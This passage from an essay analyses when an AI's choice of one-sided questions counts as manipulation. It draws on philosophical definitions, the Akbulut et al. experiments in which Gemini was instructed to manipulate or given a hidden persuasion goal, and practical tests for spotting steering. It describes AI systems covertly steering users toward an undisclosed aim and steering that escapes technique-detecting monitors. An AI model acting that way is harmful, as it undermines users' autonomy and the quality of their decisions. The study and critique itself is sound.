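| Careless influence | No, if the reasons suit her situation | Yes, if it would ask them whatever her situation | No |

Noggle's account of manipulation as trickery and Klenk's account of it as carelessness give the most useful answers. The least useful comes from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, which company rules tend to borrow. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a similar line between persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulators, who deceive them. Dana can inspect every reason in the one-sided conversation, since they are all hers, but she can't see which questions the AI left out.

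### A definition for developers

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted definitions that developers could apply to what a model writes. By their definitions, a model persuades rationally when it provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Its output is manipulative if it is likely to shape or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is also likely to degrade people's autonomy or the quality of their decisions.

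One-sided questions probably meet all three conditions. They can influence people, they exploit the tendency to judge by what comes to mind, and they leave Dana with a worse basis for deciding. Because the definition concerns likely effects, it covers such questions whether they come from a habit learned in training or from a hidden instruction. The condition about biases is the least clearly met, because everyone judges by the considerations in front of them, and it seems harsh to call that a bias.

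The researchers also list cherry-picking, or leaving out relevant information, among the ways AI can influence people. They class it as a change to the setting in which someone chooses, a category they rate as an intermediate risk, below deception and threats. They accept that any conversation directs attention somewhere, but object when it distracts people from what is most relevant. By that standard, leaving out Dana's pension is worse than leaving out the parking.

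They also mention Make Me Say, an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to get another AI, playing a human, to say a particular word without making it suspicious. The test comes closer to self-persuasion than most tests do because success depends on what the other party says, but a person can say "pension" without changing their opinion about pensions.

Akbulut and colleagues built on these definitions in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people to take one side on a public policy, or to choose one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it a hidden goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

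In the policy conversations, another model checked each reply for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards.

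The eight techniques do not include choosing questions that favor one side. A question can use some of the techniques, as "Are you sure you remember that correctly?" does, but "What is staying costing you?" uses none. An AI could steer Dana through an entire conversation with questions like the second and score zero. The similar results for the two versions also suggest that a low score is a poor predictor of how much a model with a hidden goal will influence people, although Gemini was making arguments as well as asking questions.

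The definitions also leave a gap. Akbulut and colleagues add that rational persuasion requires transparent goals. So when Gemini hid its goal and used none of the eight techniques, it was not persuading people rationally, but it was not counted as manipulating them either. The hospital's coach would fall into the same gap.

### Whether the aim has to be disclosed

Some people think an AI may steer a user with questions without announcing it, provided the aim is the user's own. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people sign up for persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. A student who has asked for help to revise every evening already knows what her AI coach's questions are for. She would find it tiresome to have each one explained, and the coaching might help her less. In the British trial of disclosure, telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its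 effect, which someone who has asked to be persuaded might count as a loss.

Others hold that an undisclosed aim makes the steering wrong even if it turns out to help. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt Noggle's view that manipulation is wrong in itself, although something more important can outweigh the wrong. Suppose an AI secretly steers Dana towards resigning, and a year later she is glad she left. She could still object that she had taken it for a neutral questioner and relied on it to raise the important considerations. If she had known its aim, she would have brought up the pension herself, so by hiding that aim the AI took away her chance to make up for what it left out.

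The two sides can agree about the student, whose coach has nothing to disclose, and about the hospital, whose aim was never Dana's. They disagree when an AI infers the aim. Perhaps Dana said last month that she wanted more time with her daughter. The AI concludes that leaving her job is the best way to get it and chooses its questions accordingly. The first side would say the AI is serving her goal. The second would answer that she chose the goal but not the conclusion, since she might also get more time by working fewer hours or moving to another department.

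The case for disclosure is stronger here because disclosing is so easy. The AI could write, "You said you wanted more time with your daughter, so I'd like to ask what leaving would make possible. Would you rather look at both sides?" If the questions then lost most of their influence, some of that influence probably came from Dana thinking they were neutral, unless she was overreacting to the disclosure.

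Disclosing its aim doesn't excuse everything an AI asks afterward. It can still ask Dana when her manager stopped respecting her, though she has never said that he did.

### Tests for a suspicious conversation

Four practical tests follow from these arguments. They can help a user or auditor decide whether a series of questions deserves a closer look, but each test gives the wrong answer in some cases.

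**Would the questioner state its aim?** The hospital's coach could hardly tell Dana, "I'm asking because your employer would like you to resign." But a questioner can have a good reason to withhold an aim. A nurse who suspects that a patient's partner is hurting the patient may ask gentle questions about life at home without saying why, in case the partner is listening, and explain once the patient is alone. This test would also miss an AI whose training gave it a habit of asking about drawbacks, because the AI would truthfully say it has no aim and go on asking about them.

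**Would the AI welcome the opposite answer?** An AI shows this by how it follows up. If Dana says she would miss her colleagues, it should ask about them as readily as it asked about her evenings. An even-handed response would be wrong, though, if someone who had drunk six beers was deciding how to get home. The AI shouldn't treat "I'll drive" and "I'll take a taxi" as equally promising answers, and nobody would call it manipulative for pressing the point.

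An auditor can easily check a transcript to see whether the AI asked for the strongest contrary reason, but the question can backfire if it comes too late. Suppose the AI spends an hour discussing the missed dinners with Dana and then asks, "What's the best reason to stay?" Dana is tired and can think only of the parking. She may take her weak answer as proof that there is no case for staying, and so become more inclined to leave. The AI would do better to ask early and follow up with a question such as "What would a colleague who decided to stay tell you?"

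**Can the user check the result?** This test works for the pupil, who can check the answer to the equation, but it wrongly flags many conversations that contain no steering. Dana can't check whether resigning is right even if the AI has asked carefully about both sides. She can check parts of it, for instance by asking the pension office what she would lose, or by refusing overtime for a month to see whether she gets home for dinner. She can also have the AI start again and ask only about what she would lose by leaving. If those questions change her mind back, her first conclusion depended heavily on which questions the AI asked, and she should wait before handing in her notice.
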